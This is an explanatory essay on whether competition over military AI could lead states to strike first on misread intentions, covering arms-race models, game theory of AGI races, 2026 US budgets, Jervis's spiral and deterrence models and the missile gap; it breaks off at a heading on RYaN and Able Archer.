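# The military AI arms race and the risk of striking first on misread intentions

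## The argument and the terms it uses

Military artificial intelligence (AI) means machine-learning systems that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting advice, command, cyber operations or weapons that select and engage targets. The great powers compete over it, and smaller states can now license capable models from private companies, as a Harvard study group noted in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Some writers on international security fear that this competition could end in a war that no government planned. Rivals cannot easily see how good each other's systems are or what they are for, so one might mistake a harmless or defensive move for the start of an attack and strike first.

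### Military AI in late 2026

The think tank CNAS (2021) compared AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine rather than to a single weapon such as a missile. Like them, military AI has many different uses. It is software, and most of the uses that armed forces have confirmed are decision support, in which programs sort data and propose options to people. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to work through large volumes of data, but he did not name them. Arab News reported in September 2026 that, according to Cooper, the tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and people would always decide what to shoot and when.

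Decision support comes closest to the use of force in targeting. Yuriy Myronenko, a former deputy defence minister of Ukraine, told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month and helped to put targets on a map. Some of the software runs on the weapon itself. *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024) described Ukrainian drones and operators that use AI to avoid obstacles and pick out possible targets. An autonomous weapon in the strict sense goes further by identifying, selecting and engaging a target with no person supervising in real time.

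Cyber operations are the least visible of these uses. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, expects AI to spread fastest there. He explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that logistics slow physical warfare, whereas AI can already act at machine speed on a computer network.

### The chain of claims

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. States that expect AI to decide future conflicts compete to field it.
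2. Each state knows little about its rival's systems and less about its rival's plans, and suspicion fills the gap.
3. Suspicion drives the work into secrecy and leads both sides to spy on and sabotage each other.
4. In that climate one side misreads a signal. An exercise, an intrusion into a network or a machine's error looks like preparation for war.
5. The side that now expects an attack strikes first.
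6. Shared norms could make every one of these steps less likely, but states have agreed on very few for military AI. And because the technology spreads, the danger grows from a contest between two powers into a problem for all states.

The claim about norms concerns how likely the steps in the sequence are, rather than adding another step. Simple arithmetic shows why advocates of the argument rely on it so heavily. Take the competition as given and suppose, for illustration, that each of the four later steps has an even chance of following from the one before. The whole sequence then has a one in sixteen chance of occurring. If norms lowered each of those chances from a half to a third, the figure would drop to one in eighty-one. A modest reduction at every step would therefore make the whole sequence much less likely, but it is a large assumption that any norm would affect every step.

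The conclusion should be treated with some caution, because a series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even if each one is plausible. But a war could start without every step occurring. For example, a false alarm can frighten a government that no rival has ever sabotaged.

### Where the argument comes from

The chain is a composite. Its best-known statements each supply some of the links and leave others out.

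In *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race*, Taddeo and Floridi (2018) wrote about conflict in computer networks. Governments had been slow to retaliate against hackers because an attacker can use common software and other people's machines, leaving the victim unsure who is responsible. AI removes some of that hesitation because an algorithm can find the source of an attack and neutralise it without establishing who is behind it. In their view, this made deterrence possible, since a victim could now punish an attack, but it could also lead to a cycle in which states adopt more aggressive AI-driven strategies, opponents respond more forcefully, and the exchange might end in a physical attack.

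Taddeo and Floridi found that states had no agreed criteria for a proportionate response and no agreed "red lines" between legal and illegal cyberattacks. A United Nations group of experts had tried to write voluntary rules, but its fifth meeting broke down in 2017. The United States wanted to build on existing law, including the law of self-defence, while Cuba, Russia and China objected that this would militarise cyberspace. Taddeo and Floridi asked regional bodies such as NATO and the EU to draw the red lines in the meantime, to make allies test AI defences against one another before deploying them, and to prepare for a third party, perhaps the UN Security Council, to rule on breaches.

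Misperception plays almost no part in this version. The states may read each other's intentions correctly and still hit back harder each time. The last step, from network attack to physical attack, is described in one sentence, without a historical case.

In *A New Arms Race and Global Stability*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Gill (2020) argued that rivals know little about each other's progress in AI. Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat who had chaired the UN's expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Cold War rivals, he wrote, could watch each other's nuclear tests and missile launches, but AI offers no such markers of progress, and its algorithms and training data are opaque by nature. As a result, "each side is guessing what the other is up to", and probably assumes more military intent and capability than the facts warrant.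 Gill expected early deployments at sea, in regions such as the Gulf and the South China Sea where shifts in the balance of power are most sensitive. He added that proliferation could turn a race among the major powers into a global one.

Gill hedged more than his title suggests. He thought it was hard to tell the nature and extent of any AI arms race, saw the contest as still largely commercial, and considered digital technology one of many influences on the global balance of power. The miscalculation he described was mostly arming too much and deploying too readily, and he did not explain how a misread signal could lead to a first strike. As remedies, he wanted autonomous weapons on the agenda of existing arms-control talks, so that states would learn about each other's intentions and doctrines, and he wanted nuclear-armed states to keep AI decision aids separate from their strategic forces.

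Two works by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, brought the argument to a wider public. They wrote the first, *The Age of AI*, with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Gardels's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* summarises the book as arguing that rivals who do not know what the other side has built or is willing to use will each pursue any advantage they can, and so deepen that uncertainty. The book recommends regular talks between adversaries about doctrine, and agreed ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis.

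The second work, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to describing the full chain. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) foresee an "existential security dilemma" in which countries cannot tell where they stand, stop publishing research or publish false results, and use AI to sabotage each other's programmes. Governments then plan for the worst case and put speed and secrecy ahead of safety. But the essay does not describe a first strike based on a misread signal. The motive it gives for moving against a rival is that whoever obtains a superintelligent AI, one more intelligent than a human, may want to make sure that nobody else does.

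### Terms for rivalry and for striking first

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. John Herz, a German scholar, coined the term in 1950. For example, a navy that lays AI-linked sensors across a strait to protect its own ships can also use them to track its rival's submarines. A spiral occurs when each side takes the other's defensive steps as proof of hostility and reacts in kind. In an arms race, rivals arm unusually fast, each in response to the other's build-up. It is debatable whether the competition over military AI qualifies as an arms race; Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition".

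The argument involves two kinds of first strike with different causes. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when it does not think the rival is about to attack. Israel did this when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive: the preemptive attacker would rather strike first than second, and the preventive attacker would rather fight sooner than later. A truly preemptive attack counts as self-defence under international law, but a preventive one usually does not.

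People often confuse preemption with prevention. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent, and RAND classes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive. The foreword to a US Army monograph by the strategist Colin S. Gray says that officials and many analysts had confused uncontroversial preemption with controversial prevention.

Confusing preemptive with preventive attacks matters for military AI because only an unfounded preemptive attack fits the argument as stated. It depends on a misread intention, since the attacker wrongly believes it is about to be attacked. A preventive attacker may have read its rival correctly. It sees the rival making real progress, dislikes where that progress leads, and acts while it still can. A hotline might correct a preemptive attacker's false belief, but a preventive attacker may not have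 one.

Both decisions depend partly on the first-strike advantage, which is how much better off a state is if it strikes first than if its enemy does. This advantage includes political as well as military effects. In October 1973, Israel chose not to strike Egypt first because the diplomatic damage would have outweighed a considerable military benefit.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or to arm rapidly. The Cold War superpowers protected it by signing a treaty that banned nationwide missile defences and by putting missiles on submarines that could survive a first strike. Gill notes that AI that helped a navy follow those submarines out of port would put this arrangement at risk. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, stresses that war can still happen in a stable relationship, but only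 when a government deliberately chooses it. His definition refers to pressure to launch a "preventive strike" and, two sentences later, a "preemptive strike". He also doubts that AI must weaken stability. Militaries want systems that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation, and the evidence on AI in nuclear forces is too thin to settle the question either way.

Unlike deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation happens when one side takes an action that it did not expect others to see as escalation, and the conflict grows as a result. For instance, a state might send a drone to photograph a disputed reef, and its rival might mistake the flight for the start of a landing.

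### Norms and confidence-building measures

A norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, of how states behave, which other states can use to judge whether an act is normal or alarming. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. If that expectation holds, a state that handed launch decisions to a machine would alarm everyone, while keeping officers in charge would reassure others a little. On military AI more broadly, the Belfer Center's study group found several overlapping non-binding frameworks but no global agreement.

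A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lets rivals understand each other better without limiting their arms. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the purpose as reducing ambiguity and mistrust or preventing escalation, and its broader definition includes verification and some military constraints. Writers on AI most readily cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example. Horowitz suggests using it as the model for an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", a forum where states would share information about how they deploy systems with machine learning. Confidence-building measures can also help create norms, so proposals often include both.

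### The separate contest over AGI

Writers also make this argument about the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Taddeo and Floridi wrote about the specialised systems of their day, as did Gill. Horowitz explicitly sets AGI aside and considers only algorithms that do a particular task. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie move from military AI to superintelligence within a few paragraphs, and readers can easily miss the change.

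The first difference is in the stakes. A better targeting system gives an army an edge in a battle, whereas those who fear an AGI race suppose that the winner might gain lasting control over everyone else. That supposition makes prevention the natural worry. Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, Maginative's summary of their paper, describes incentives for "preventive strikes" if one nation seems to pull ahead, then calls the sabotage "preemptive". Schmidt co-wrote this proposal and both works with Kissinger, so agreement among the three works is weaker support than it would be from unconnected authors.

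*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes a debate over whether the greatest risk lies in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives or in the race itself. The kinds of evidence available for military AI and AGI also differ. Researchers can examine military AI's record in Ukraine and Iran, but nobody can infer from the speed of Admiral Cooper's data tools whether a government would attack a data centre to stop a rival's AGI.

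## How competition over military AI feeds on itself

The argument starts from the claim that states compete to field military AI, but this competition feeds on itself only if each side's effort makes the other side try harder. Two armies might both buy AI because it is useful, as they once both bought lorries, without either purchase causing the other.

### Richardson's two-state model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, wrote down the simplest model of this process between the world wars. Two states hold armaments x and y. The first state arms faster the more its rival has, at a rate k1, and slows down as its own arsenal becomes a burden, at a rate a1. A constant, g1, stands for the grievances and ambitions that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The second state behaves in the same way:

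dx/dt = k1·y − a1·x + g1

dy/dt = k2·x − a2·y + g2

Suppose the first state permanently adds one unit of arms. The second state responds by adding k2/a2 units, the point at which the extra cost offsets its extra alarm. The first state then adds k1/a1 times that amount, or (k1·k2)/(a1·a2) units. If this fraction is less than one, each round of additions is smaller than the last and the two arsenals level off. If it is greater than one, each round is larger and the arsenals grow without limit.

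Near that threshold, a small change in k has a large effect on the final level of arms. Two identical states with a = 0.4 and g = 1 each level off at 5 units of arms when k = 0.2, at 10 when k = 0.3, and at 25 when k = 0.36. When k = 0.4, their arms never level off.

In Richardson's model, each state knows exactly what arms the other has. Suppose instead that the two states with k = 0.3 each overestimate the other's arsenal by 50%. Each then reacts to the real arsenal as if k were 0.45, and a race that would have settled at 10 units never settles. Gill worries that rivals assume more capability than the facts warrant, which would feed the race in the same way. Commercial AI could also make cost less of a restraint, because private investors pay for most of the development and armies can buy the result.

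States in the model react automatically, and Richardson himself described it as what people would do if they did not stop to think. It covers only two states, although adding a third can set off a race among countries that would be stable in pairs. It also needs measurable quantities for x and y. The British and German admiralties could count battleships before 1914, but nobody has a comparable unit for military AI.

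### Two games, and what RAND found

Governments deliberate at least some of the time, and game theory is the usual way to model their choices. In the two games relevant here, each state either races or holds back, and both states would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The games differ in what a state would do if it were certain its rival was holding back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it knew its rival was holding back, because it would gain a lead. It would also race if it knew its rival was racing, to avoid falling behind. Better information about the rival therefore wouldn't change its choice in a single round. In an assurance game, a state that knew its rival was holding back would hold back too. It races only because it doubts the rival, and good information can remove that doubt. Anyone who proposes talks and notifications to stop the race is therefore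 assuming that military AI is an assurance game, or at least that the states will play many rounds.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) showed that the same contest can take either form. Their RAND report is about AGI, not today's military AI. In their model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating also brings a danger, such as an uncontrolled AI or a conflict between great powers, which reduces both countries' payoffs by c even if only one of them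 accelerated.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the country's expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the structure of the assurance game.

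Some invented numbers show the difference. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that the gain from accelerating is 16. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows:

| Outcome | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 34 | 19 |

When the danger lowers the country's payoff by 10, it does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. When the danger lowers the payoff by 25, the country does better by keeping to the baseline if its rival does too. But if the rival accelerates, the country should also accelerate, because it gets 35 instead of 19. Holding back would no longer avoid the danger, since the rival's acceleration has already exposed both countries to it.

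These payoffs also show how much trust restraint requires. With a cost of 25, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 64 per cent likely to do the same (the gain of 16 divided by the cost of 25). An inspection that raised its confidence from 50 to 70 per cent would change its decision. With a cost of 10, the ratio is 1.6, so the country should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

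If both governments learned that the danger would lower their payoffs by 25, not 10, they would move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, even if they learned nothing new about each other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared assessment of the risks could give the United States and China a reason to cooperate, but only if each could verify what the other was doing.

Governments revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race in rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which has probability p, both countries collect an interim return on their AI work so far. Let C be a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If countries keep the same pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when C − F > (1 − p)/p × (the gain from accelerating − c).

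In the example with a gain of 16 and a cost of 10, restraint fails in a single round. An interim advantage of just over 0.67 is enough to sustain it if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but the advantage has to be more than 6 if that chance is 50 per cent. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, even if the rival has not changed.

Each country could also hold back while threatening to accelerate for good if the other accelerates. This works if AGI is unlikely in any one round and both countries benefit more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration. But a country can only punish acceleration it can detect, so information about the rival becomes valuable again when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated.

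Another RAND author, Root (2026), is less hopeful about repetition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as countries that can sabotage each other. In a single round, both choose sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does the possibility of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries. Whether repeated dealings help therefore depends on the model's other assumptions.

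The AGI model of Abraham and colleagues may not fully apply to military AI. In their model, AGI is a single prize that ends the game, whereas an army adds better targeting or logistics software year after year and its rival can copy some of it. The gain from being first is probably smaller for military AI, and the shared danger may be too, so it is unclear which game applies. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks and rewards, which they list as a limitation. This limitation is serious for the argument about misread intentions, because neither country in the model can be mistaken about what the other wants.

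### Strategies and programmes in 2025 and 2026

American policy treats speed as the way to win. In a January 2026 memo on the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), formerly the US Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One will develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another is meant to turn technical intelligence about adversaries into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification.

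Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but he came close to claiming that the benefits of accelerating outweigh the harms. A government that believes this has the incentives of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance about China would not slow it down.

China's official documents also give AI a central place in military modernisation. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentized" warfare as on the horizon. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and of ways to counter them. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, notes that in a 2025 exercise China showed off four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons. He says an AI arms race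 is already under way but gives no figures for it.

These public documents show two countries pursuing the same technology, but they don't establish that each is reacting to the other. In the memo, Hegseth referred repeatedly to adversaries but did not name China, and he wrote that innovation in America's private sector was fuelling the race. The Department of War's plans for drones cite lessons from recent conflicts. In Richardson's terms, much of this belongs in g, the reasons a state has for arming regardless of its rival, rather than in k. Classified plans may look different, and officials who speak of a race presumably have a rival in mind.

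### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition over military AI was not an arms race. He used a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which the military spending of two or more states had to grow abnormally fast at the same time. The growth had to come from the rivalry itself and not from domestic pressures, and the states had to have roughly comparable capabilities. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25 per cent.

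Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals, but thought that military spending on AI did not meet the definition of an arms race. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the total. He also argued that AI is too general a technology to count as a weapon, and that most private investment in it is unrelated to weapons.

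Scharre's spending figure no longer reflects what the Pentagon wants to spend. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", about 7 per cent of a total request of $1,450 billion. The two largest items are $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, and $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure. The remaining $2.9 billion would be split between classified work on "AI-enabled deterrence" ($2.4 billion) and Hegseth's pace-setting projects ($0.5 billion).

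The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the rise in the whole budget at about 42 per cent, far above Wallace's threshold. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a small office that tests drones and other systems, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year.

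However, these figures exaggerate the spending on AI. The drone money includes $14.4 billion for defending against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, compared with $4.5 billion for the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together. Harrison, an analyst, also said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the department would spread the $53.6 billion over five years. Without the drone money, the remaining AI items come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 per cent of the request. That is almost five times the share Scharre cited, although the two counts cover different things.

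Congress has not agreed to pay for any of this either. All $102.5 billion sits in a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. About a month before the fiscal year began in October 2026, CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* described the package's fate as uncertain. By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". In remarks reported in Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), he added that any smaller package would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

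The bills before Congress would provide far less than the request. The Senate version has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The House Appropriations Committee would give the autonomous warfare group $1 billion. If Congress approves only about $1.1 trillion for defence, the budget will grow by roughly 8 per cent before inflation, which is fast but below Wallace's threshold. China announced a 7.2 per cent rise in its defence budget for 2025, the same rate as in each of the previous two years. Official Chinese figures may leave out a good deal, but they show steady growth. Scharre's conclusion still holds on Wallace's definition, though it would be much harder to defend if Congress passed the full request and China increased its own spending in response.

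A better objection to Scharre's argument is that AI's share of a budget measures size, while Wallace's test concerns growth. A race in software might barely appear in defence budgets, since companies pay to develop the models and an extra copy costs little. Scharre's point about generality is harder to dismiss, because the same computing centre can run a maintenance schedule or a targeting system. Even a large budget for AI infrastructure is therefore weak evidence of how much of it will go to weapons.

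Scharre later put it more bluntly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calling AI "not even a priority" next to the F-35 fighter and citing a Bloomberg estimate that it received about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He described an "adoption competition" instead. The leading American AI companies might be six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese rivals, but he thought the US military was five or ten years behind the companies. A military that far behind gains much more from learning to use the models it can already get than from a better one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2026) likewise describes China's progress as more an "adoption contest" than a technology contest.

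If Scharre is right, the feedback between rivals should be weaker than talk of a race suggests. When an army struggles to adopt software, the main obstacles are its own habits and procurement rules, and news of rivals' progress will not change those quickly. But Hegseth's memo is partly an attempt to use that news to change them faster, and fear of falling behind is a good argument for persuading a reluctant bureaucracy.

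Scharre also considered the competition unsafe. He saw it as a security dilemma, and two of its effects do not depend on spending. One is an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more decisions because the other might, until events move too fast for commanders to control. The other is a race to field systems before testing them properly. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, shows that deadlines can cut testing short even without a close rival. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 US service members. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre worried that China's military might take greater risks of this kind because it believes it is behind.

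### Arms races and war

Even a real arms race need not end in war. Wallace's 1979 article, the source of Scharre's definition, is the best-known attempt to measure the connection between arms races and war. Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war. Only 3 of the 71 disputes without an arms race ended in war.

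Other political scientists soon questioned those numbers. Wallace had divided large wars into pairs of opposing states, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 war cases. Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983, combining such pairs and using a different measure of military build-ups. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and ten of the thirteen wars had followed no mutual build-up.

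Susan Sample returned to the debate in the 1990s and compared the competing measures. She found that disputes were more likely to escalate during a mutual build-up, even after she allowed for other causes, but the effect was much smaller than Wallace's counts implied. The evidence for this effect among great powers comes mainly from before 1945. Nuclear weapons appear to have made leaders more careful, which matters for the United States and China because both have them.

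Even a solid correlation would not show that arms races cause wars. Two states in a bitter territorial dispute are likely both to arm against each other and to fight, and the dispute may explain both. A government that expects a war will arm for it, in which case the prospect of war causes the build-up. Wallace, Diehl and Sample also drew their samples from disputes that had already broken out, so they could not count arms races that deterred a confrontation or ended quietly. If there were many such races, these studies make arms races look more dangerous than they are.

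The results are also hard to apply to AI. These researchers identified arms races from growth in total military spending, so a software race that barely changed defence budgets would not count as one. They also did not test whether the wars began because one side misread the other, so Wallace's 23 cases could all have been deliberate wars between governments that understood each other.

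## Why rivals misjudge each other's AI and intentions

Competition over military AI can end in a war that neither side wanted only if at least one government misjudges what its rival's systems can do or what the rival plans to do with them. Misjudging the systems often leads to misjudging the plans, because a state that overrates its rival's abilities will find the rival's ordinary moves more alarming.

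### What an outsider can see

Gill noted that Cold War rivals could watch each other's missile launches, but military AI has no equivalent. It also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the volume from Perry World House and RAND, says the important progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, warns that an advance made inside a small data centre might be essentially impossible for an adversary to see.

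Computing power is easier to observe. Large data centres show up in satellite photographs and use a lot of electricity, so an analyst can estimate how big a model a rival could train. But Pruet and colleagues point out that the same model can do more when it has more computing power to reason with before it answers. A spy who stole a copy would therefore not know its limits without running it on as much hardware as the rival might use. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output each country can sustain, and how quickly it could redirect its computers to a national emergency. Those figures would help analysts judge the scale of a rival's effort, but not its purpose.

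An analyst in this position can say which capabilities the rival might have, but not which it probably has. Planners tend to prepare for the higher estimates because underrating the rival may lose them a war, while overrating it wastes money.

Software updates make the problem worse. New missile silos take a long time to build, so a count from last month's satellite photographs is still roughly right. But a navy could watch a rival's drone boats for a year and correctly conclude that they can only patrol. An update could then enable the boats to hunt submarines as a group, with no visible change to their hulls. A cautious planner will therefore prepare for the most dangerous thing the boats could do with better software, whatever they have done so far.

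Civilian and military AI also share models and chips. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often work identically. Inspectors could not check the military uses without also exposing the rival's economic secrets. Without inspections, a planner has no firm reason to exclude any of the rival's commercial AI when comparing the two sides' military strength. Kreps adds that companies lead much of the development and follow their own timetables, which can confuse the signals a government sends. A company that bought chips early to avoid a price rise might appear to be helping its government mobilise.

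Published test scores do little to settle how capable a rival's AI is. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, unscientific and frequently wrong. Even a sound test may reveal little about how a system would cope with jammed signals, dirty sensors and an enemy trying to fool it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. A planner choosing between such claims has the same reason as before to prepare for the more alarming one.

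Poor information can also make a government complacent rather than fearful, as Pruet and colleagues note. Rendall and colleagues describe two states going to war because each thinks it will win. Such a war would begin with overconfidence, not a false alarm. States also hide some capabilities on purpose, which adds to both kinds of error.

### Jervis's two models

A state could know everything about a rival's weapons and still not know the rival's intentions. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave two accounts of how states misjudge intentions in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

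In Robert Jervis's spiral model, two states that mainly want to be safe can still provoke each other. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too, so it sees hostility as the only reason for the rival to arm. Threats increase the tension, while reassurance can reduce it. The usual historical example is the lead-up to war in 1914.

In the deterrence model, the rival really wants to expand. The danger is that others will underrate its hostility, or that it will underrate their willingness to fight. If they give way over something small, it expects them to give way over something larger, so concessions may bring war closer and firmness can prevent it. The usual example is Germany in the 1930s.

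A government that applies the wrong model may cause the war it is trying to prevent. Jervis did not think either model fitted every rivalry, and he saw that disputes over them were often really about a particular state's aims. In a 1978 article he added that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Military AI often meets the second condition, since the same boats can patrol or attack.

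A build-up alone does not show whether a rival is afraid or aggressive, because both kinds of state arm. Its response to a concession is more informative. A rival that armed out of fear should slow down once the other side gives up something valuable enough to be convincing, while one that wants to expand should ask for more. Its behavior when the other side is weak also helps to distinguish the two, since an expansionist state will exploit the weakness and a frightened one can relax. A state that is really afraid will also take precautions when it thinks nobody is watching, whereas one that is only pretending has reason to take them only when others can see.

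These tests can mislead too. A frightened state might dismiss a concession as a trick, and a patient aggressor might wait for a better opportunity. The tests are also risky, because a concession to an aggressor may be hard to take back.

### How an ambiguous move changes a belief

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is preparing an attack. The rival's autonomous submarines then leave port and disperse without explanation. The state believes that this would happen 80 per cent of the time if the rival were preparing an attack, and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. Its new belief should be:

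(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

The state now thinks an attack is slightly more likely than not, and its logic is correct. But the rival may have dispersed the submarines for an exercise, or to protect them because it feared an attack too.

How strongly a move indicates hostile intent depends heavily on how often a peaceful rival would make the same move. Nobody has years of records from which to estimate that rate for a new kind of submarine. The table varies only that rate and holds the other numbers fixed.

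| Chance that a peaceful rival disperses its submarines | Belief in an attack after the dispersal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 30% |

In the last row, the dispersal is equally likely either way, so it should not change the state's belief. The result also depends on the starting belief. At the original rates, a state that began with only a 5 per cent suspicion would reach about 12 per cent after the same dispersal.

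Two common mistakes would push the state's belief too high. One is to count the same evidence twice. If the rival's ships also stopped using their radios, and the state treated this as separate evidence of equal weight, its belief would rise from 53 to 75 per cent. But if a single exercise explained both moves, the second should add little or nothing. The other mistake is to ignore quiet days, as happens when an intelligence service reports only alarming signs. If the submarines stayed in port when the state was watching for a dispersal, its belief should fall from 30 to about 11 per cent.

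### The missile gap

The United States greatly misjudged Soviet missile capability in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to forecast how many intercontinental missiles it would build. They had little direct evidence because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted about missiles he did not have. In a 1958 estimate, now declassified, the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could deploy about 500 by the early 1960s. This was an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians treated it as a forecast of actual production. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the predicted "missile gap".

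Officials also favoured numbers that suited their own services. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and its intelligence analysts favoured the highest figures, while Army and Navy analysts favoured much lower ones.

A declassified US intelligence estimate from September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 missile launchers, fewer than the United States had. Satellite photographs had let US intelligence agencies count the launchers and correct, within months, an error that had lasted several years. Satellites could not measure a rival's military AI in the same way.

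Better information did not calm the rivalry, though. The Kennedy administration still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Accurate knowledge of an imbalance can also frighten the weaker side. In October 1961 the administration publicly described America's lead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

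### RYaN and Able Archer

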